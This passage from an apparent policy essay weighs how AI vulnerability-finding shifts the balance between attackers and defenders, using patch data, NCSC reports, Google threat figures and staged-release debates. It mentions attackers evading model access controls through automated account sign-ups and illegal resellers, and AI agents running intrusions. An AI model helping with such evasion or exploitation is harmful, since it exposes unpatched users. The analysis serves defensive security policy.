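The PHP figures are harder to interpret because the release coincided with public descriptions of the flaws and worldwide news coverage. Of the 1,187 addresses that CrowdSec saw in five days, about 98% first appeared after the release, but the patch itself may have caused only part of that rise. Five days after the fix became available, there was still no reliable public exploit. Wiz described the necessary chain of steps as exceptionally complex, so an exploit for a simpler bug might have appeared sooner.

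Keeping a fix secret for longer is risky too. Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, which suggests that other people with similar tools could have found it. This is only modest evidence, since both were part of a program that directed strong models at PHP. The attempt on October 17 is more direct evidence of the risk. Once a fix exists, it is usually safer to release it promptly and shorten the time users take to install it.

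In October 2026, Moody's found that organizations typically take three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. A VirusTotal analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Fewer than 2% had been on the latest release just before the fix. These figures are not counts of vulnerable servers. Talos, Cisco's security group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

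Firewall rules can protect some PHP servers for a while. Cloudflare (2026) switched on rules for its customers before PHP disclosed the flaws, and CrowdSec's rule was working almost four hours before the fix. Such rules block only the attack patterns their designers anticipate. Even after the update is installed, running PHP processes keep using the old code until someone restarts them.

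## What attackers and defenders each gain

A fuzzer works equally well for anyone who runs it. When AFL saves an input that crashes an image library, the developer can use that input to fix the bug, and an attacker can use it as the starting point for an exploit. AFL has been publicly available since 2013, so fuzzers were dual-use tools long before AI agents could find bugs.

But an attacker with a fuzzer still has a lot to do, from writing a harness to turning a crash into an exploit and getting it to a victim. Few people have the skills to do all of this, and their time is limited. Language models help with every step, so they could change the balance between attack and defense far more than fuzzers did.

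### Skill, speed, scale and price

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient, and let them attack more targets. The NCSC doesn't expect AI to change what attackers want.

Finding a simple bug already takes much less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin with over 40,000 active installations. Otto used two free language models, one of which also suggested what kind of software to examine. Finding, testing and reporting the flaw took six hours, and a third party confirmed it within a day.

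One success doesn't show how often other beginners would fail. The flaw was also fairly simple, and an attacker could use it only by tricking a logged-in administrator. Otto is probably right, though, that many people are now discovering they can do this, and some will have bad intentions.

Speed matters most for small oversights. Attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years, according to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). As an example of scale, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI.

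Low prices help defenders too, but they may change which victims are worth attacking. For example, an attack that takes $5,000 of skilled labor isn't worth carrying out against a small company if it would bring in $2,000 on average, but it becomes profitable if an agent can do the same work for $200. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra to get through a simulated company network was $168. That makes this a realistic concern, although nobody was watching that network for intruders.

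### Advantages on each side

Developers have their program's source code and know what it is supposed to do. They can scan each change before release, as Google does every day with V8. They may also get strong models before the public does. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how organizations could use AI to keep an advantage over attackers by hardening their systems, detecting intruders and responding automatically.

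Access to source code gives defenders only a limited advantage, because much important software, including PHP, V8 and the Linux kernel, is open source and attackers can read it too. Scanning code before release is a much stronger advantage, because a bug that never ships needs no patch and can't be used by attackers. But scanning before release doesn't protect old code already running on millions of machines. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects such scanning to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but warns of a "critical window of risk" before then.

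An attacker targeting a single internet-facing program needs only one flaw, while its defenders have to fix them all. This traditional argument for the attacker's advantage is less accurate for an attack on a whole company, where the intruder has to complete many steps and a single alarm may be enough to stop them. One flaw therefore gives an attacker a large advantage only where nobody is monitoring for intrusions, which is common.

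Slow patching seems a more serious problem, because attackers can learn from a public fix long before many organizations install it.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, adds that attackers can automate their work more safely than defenders can. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's agent often has no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using. A bad firewall rule can shut down a business as effectively as an attack, so Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action.

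Chismon's argument applies better to people who run networks than to people who write software. A developer can confirm a bug by rerunning an input, and can test a patch on a copy that nobody depends on. AI agents should therefore help defenders more before software is released than in the live networks where attackers do damage.

### Are there too many bugs to fix?

Fixing a bug protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. How likely that is depends partly on how many bugs there are.

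Suppose an attacker can afford enough searching to have a 2% chance of finding any particular exploitable bug in a program. If n such bugs remain, and the chances are independent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Exploitable bugs at first | Attacker's chance at first | After developers fix 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

Fixing 18 bugs in the first program stops most attackers, but fixing 1,800 in the second barely lowers an attacker's chance of success. The second program's developers would have to fix 99% of its bugs just to bring that chance down to 33%.

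This example understates how useful it is to fix bugs, because it assumes all bugs are equally hard to find. In practice, attackers and developers both tend to find the easy ones first, so developers remove the bugs that attackers were most likely to find.

How much defenders gain from scanning their own code depends on the rediscovery rate, or how often two people searching separately find the same bug. If the rate is high, scanning is very effective, but keeping a known bug secret is dangerous because someone else will probably find it soon. Keeping a bug quiet while developers work on it is less risky when the rate is low, but a fix will then seldom remove a bug that an attacker has found.

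The available evidence points to a moderate rate of overlap between the bugs that different searches find. The overlap between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on V8 was about 25% in practice and perhaps 60% in principle. In Echo's test of three language models, 17% of the potential issues came from more than one model. These searches all covered the same code at about the same time. An attacker and a defender who choose their targets separately would probably overlap less.

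The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and checking how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. Here, Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities in V8 are the marked catch, and Big Sleep found about 16 of them, or 43%. If Big Sleep also found 43% of all the vulnerabilities in V8, its total of 45 would imply that there were about 104, of which the two tools missed 38.

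This estimate could easily be too high or too low. Developers may fix a bug before the second tool can find it, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Some bugs may also be nearly impossible for either tool to find, and the calculation would miss most of those.

Older software clearly has many bugs. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers could be clearing a finite backlog, or the supply of bugs could be practically endless. If it is finite, the rate of discovery should eventually fall, as it does after a project's first few sessions on OSS-Fuzz.

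So far, though, each new kind of tool has found another backlog of bugs. Radare2, for example, received its 372 reports after years of fuzzing and an earlier AI scan. A given tool may well run out of bugs to find, but stronger models keep arriving, and nobody knows how long they will go on finding more.

The answer probably also varies between programs. Developers could plausibly remove nearly all the exploitable bugs from a small library that seldom changes. A browser gets new code every day, so its developers can only try to fix bugs faster than they add them. If bugs are too numerous to fix one by one, it makes more sense to remove whole classes of them, for instance by using a language that checks memory accesses, and to limit what an attacker can do after getting in.

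### What Google has seen

The best figures on vulnerabilities in use come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that 50% of the vulnerabilities Google judged likely to have been found by AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Remote code execution is one of the worst things a vulnerability can allow, because it lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network.

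This doesn't show that AI is naturally better at finding dangerous bugs. Google thinks much of the difference comes from researchers aiming their agents at critical systems instead of scanning widely. Public records also omit many AI discoveries, and those that people publicize may be unusually serious.

Google's own risk ratings show a smaller difference than the headline figure suggests. Google rated 39% of the likely AI discoveries as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest, and 58% as medium risk, compared with 28%. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so AI discoveries were apparently no more likely to be in the most dangerous group.

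Attackers exploited an average of 18 different vulnerabilities a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days, which attackers use before a patch is public, rose from 8 a month to 11. The other vulnerabilities, which already had a public patch, rose from about 2.5 a month to 7 and account for roughly 60% of the increase. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9 zero-days a month.

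Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyze patches and published exploit code. That would explain the pattern, but the figures don't show what tools the attackers used. The number of exploited vulnerabilities remains tiny compared with the more than 10,000 that researchers and companies were disclosing each month by July.

A case from February 2026 shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and five more groups followed within a week. Finding the flaw may have prevented a worse attack on BeyondTrust's customers later, but only customers who patched within days were safe from these groups.

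### The first AI-developed zero-day exploit

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it against many victims. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google told the developers, who fixed the flaw.

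Google concluded from the exploit's code, with "high confidence", that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The script had tutorial-like explanations, a tidy, textbook-like style and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code.

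The practical effect was probably small. An attacker needed a valid username and password to use the bypass. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the planned attack, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered it too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's yearly counts include only vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was available, so this case might not qualify.

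The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted the rules' purpose. An ordinary fuzzer would have missed this logic error, so attackers who use language models can look for bugs in places where years of fuzzing offer little protection.

### Old weaknesses, exploited faster

In late September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but attacks had not risen comparably. By November 24, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were running agent software originally built for security testing, using cheap open-weight models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

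The NCSC stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Compared with human attackers, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This evidence is important because it comes from real incidents, but the NCSC didn't say how many. It may also underrepresent attacks in which a skilled attacker quietly asks a model for advice, because investigators can recognize a noisy agent much more easily.

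Still, the incidents fit well with the NCSC's earlier forecast for the years to 2027. The agency expected AI tools to enable more groups to break into systems, and the gap to grow between organizations that keep up and those that don't. The attacks so far seem to have depended more on neglected systems than on brilliant new exploits.

The NCSC's tone changed on December 1, after two OpenAI models got through AISI's hardest simulated network. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency told organizations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its view that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. The NCSC added that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected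 organization.

The two statements are compatible because in November the agency described what attackers were doing, mostly with cheaper models, and in December it described what the best models could do. The agency expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027, and it now advises organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies can try to help defenders by giving them strong models first. Tidy's *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* describes how Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos so that governments, technology companies and banks could secure their systems before a general release. Horne thought such tools could be good for security overall if the tools themselves were secure.

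The main argument for a staged release is that it gives defenders time to find and fix bugs before attackers have the same tool. The company can also watch how a small group uses the model and correct problems before millions of people have it.

One weakness is that the company chooses who gets the head start. Banks and large technology firms are obvious choices, but they depend on open-source software whose maintainers may be volunteers. A head start also helps only if patches get installed. If developers need three months to fix a bug and their customers need three more to install the update, a six-month head start is used up.

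A commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute, argues that capabilities like Mythos's are likely to spread to other developers, and cites similar work at OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. It predicts that once attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to what people can still add, such as niche skills or insider access.

This is a good argument against relying on restricted access for long. But even a few months of it are valuable if the maintainers of widely used software get access early and have the money to fix the bugs they find.

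Vetted access can continue after a general release. The company can block dangerous requests from most users but allow them for people whose identity and work it has checked. This lets defenders test exploits without giving the same help to everyone. But volunteers and independent researchers may struggle to qualify, and criminals look for ways around the checks. Google has found attackers using automated systems to register accounts and avoid usage limits, and attackers can also get access through the illegal resellers that the NCSC describes. These controls can make misuse slower and more expensive, but they won't stop a determined group.

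### Models that anyone can run

The main concern about open-weight models is that nobody can control who uses them, and the NCSC's November report is fairly direct evidence that attackers are using them.

Defenders also benefit substantially from open-weight models. They can scan private code without sending it to another company or needing anyone's permission. The models can also be cheap for what they do. In Team Atlanta's test, Gondar triggered 85% as many vulnerabilities with the open-weight model GLM-5 as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about an eighth of the cost. A volunteer project may only be able to afford the cheaper model.

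The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest when models of similar ability are already freely available, because one more adds little for attackers, and weakest when the model is well ahead of the others. Unlike a closed release, an open one can't be reversed, so it seems reasonable to ask for much better evidence of safety before openly releasing such a model. If developers waited several months, defenders would still get the model eventually.

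### How long to keep a bug secret

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher keeps a bug secret while the developers fix it, so that attackers don't learn of it when every user is still exposed. A deadline, such as OSS-Fuzz's 90 days, prevents developers from ignoring the report forever.

AI makes it harder to decide how long to keep a reported bug secret. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker finds the bug independently. Over three months, the risk is about 14%. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month risk rises to about 49%, which favors shorter disclosure deadlines. But maintainers also have far more reports to handle, so many can't work any faster, and publishing an unfixed bug would immediately expose their users to attack.

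A single deadline for every bug therefore makes less sense than it used to. Developers should first fix the bugs that other people are most likely to find, and a bug that a scan found with little effort is a better candidate than one that took an expert months. Publishing the fix before a full explanation or a working exploit also gives users a little time to install it, though attackers can still study the patch.

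Some flaws are too broad to fix with a single patch. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. They also moved up their own switch to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect.

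Withholding a method makes sense when replacing the vulnerable systems will take years, because publication would help attackers long before most users could respond. But outsiders then can't check the result or decide which systems to replace first, and they have to trust companies that also sell the models involved. Secrecy also won't work for long if others can repeat the discovery. A reasonable compromise is to give the details to a wider group of independent experts and maintainers of the affected systems, and to tell everyone else which replacements are safe.

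### Should researchers keep publishing fuzzers?

Published fuzzing research is much less concerning than a capable general model. A better way to choose seeds or mutations gives an attacker only crashes, often just slightly more than AFL++ finds, and the attacker still needs the same harnesses and skills. A general model can help a beginner with the whole process, on almost any software.

Defenders also have an advantage with public fuzzers that they don't automatically have with AI agents, because Google has already run these fuzzers on OSS-Fuzz projects for years. Each additional bug takes exponentially more computing time to find, so an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on the same harness would need far more computing power than Google to find many bugs that Google missed. Defenders don't have this advantage with software that nobody fuzzes, but the best solution is for them to start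 fuzzing it, and published tools make that easier.

Some fuzzing research could be more directly useful to attackers. A directed fuzzer such as DeepGo can help a developer test a patch, and in principle it could also help an attacker reach the bug that the patch reveals. But an attacker who learns how to guide a search toward a line of code is still a long way from having a working exploit. Researchers can publish such a method and its code while keeping unfixed bugs and the inputs that trigger them private, as is already normal in the field.

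More caution seems sensible for a system that automatically turns patches into working exploits. Defenders can use it to decide which updates are urgent, but attackers can use the exploits directly, and people who are slow to patch would suffer most of the harm. Researchers could publish the results and share the full system only with people who need it for defense.
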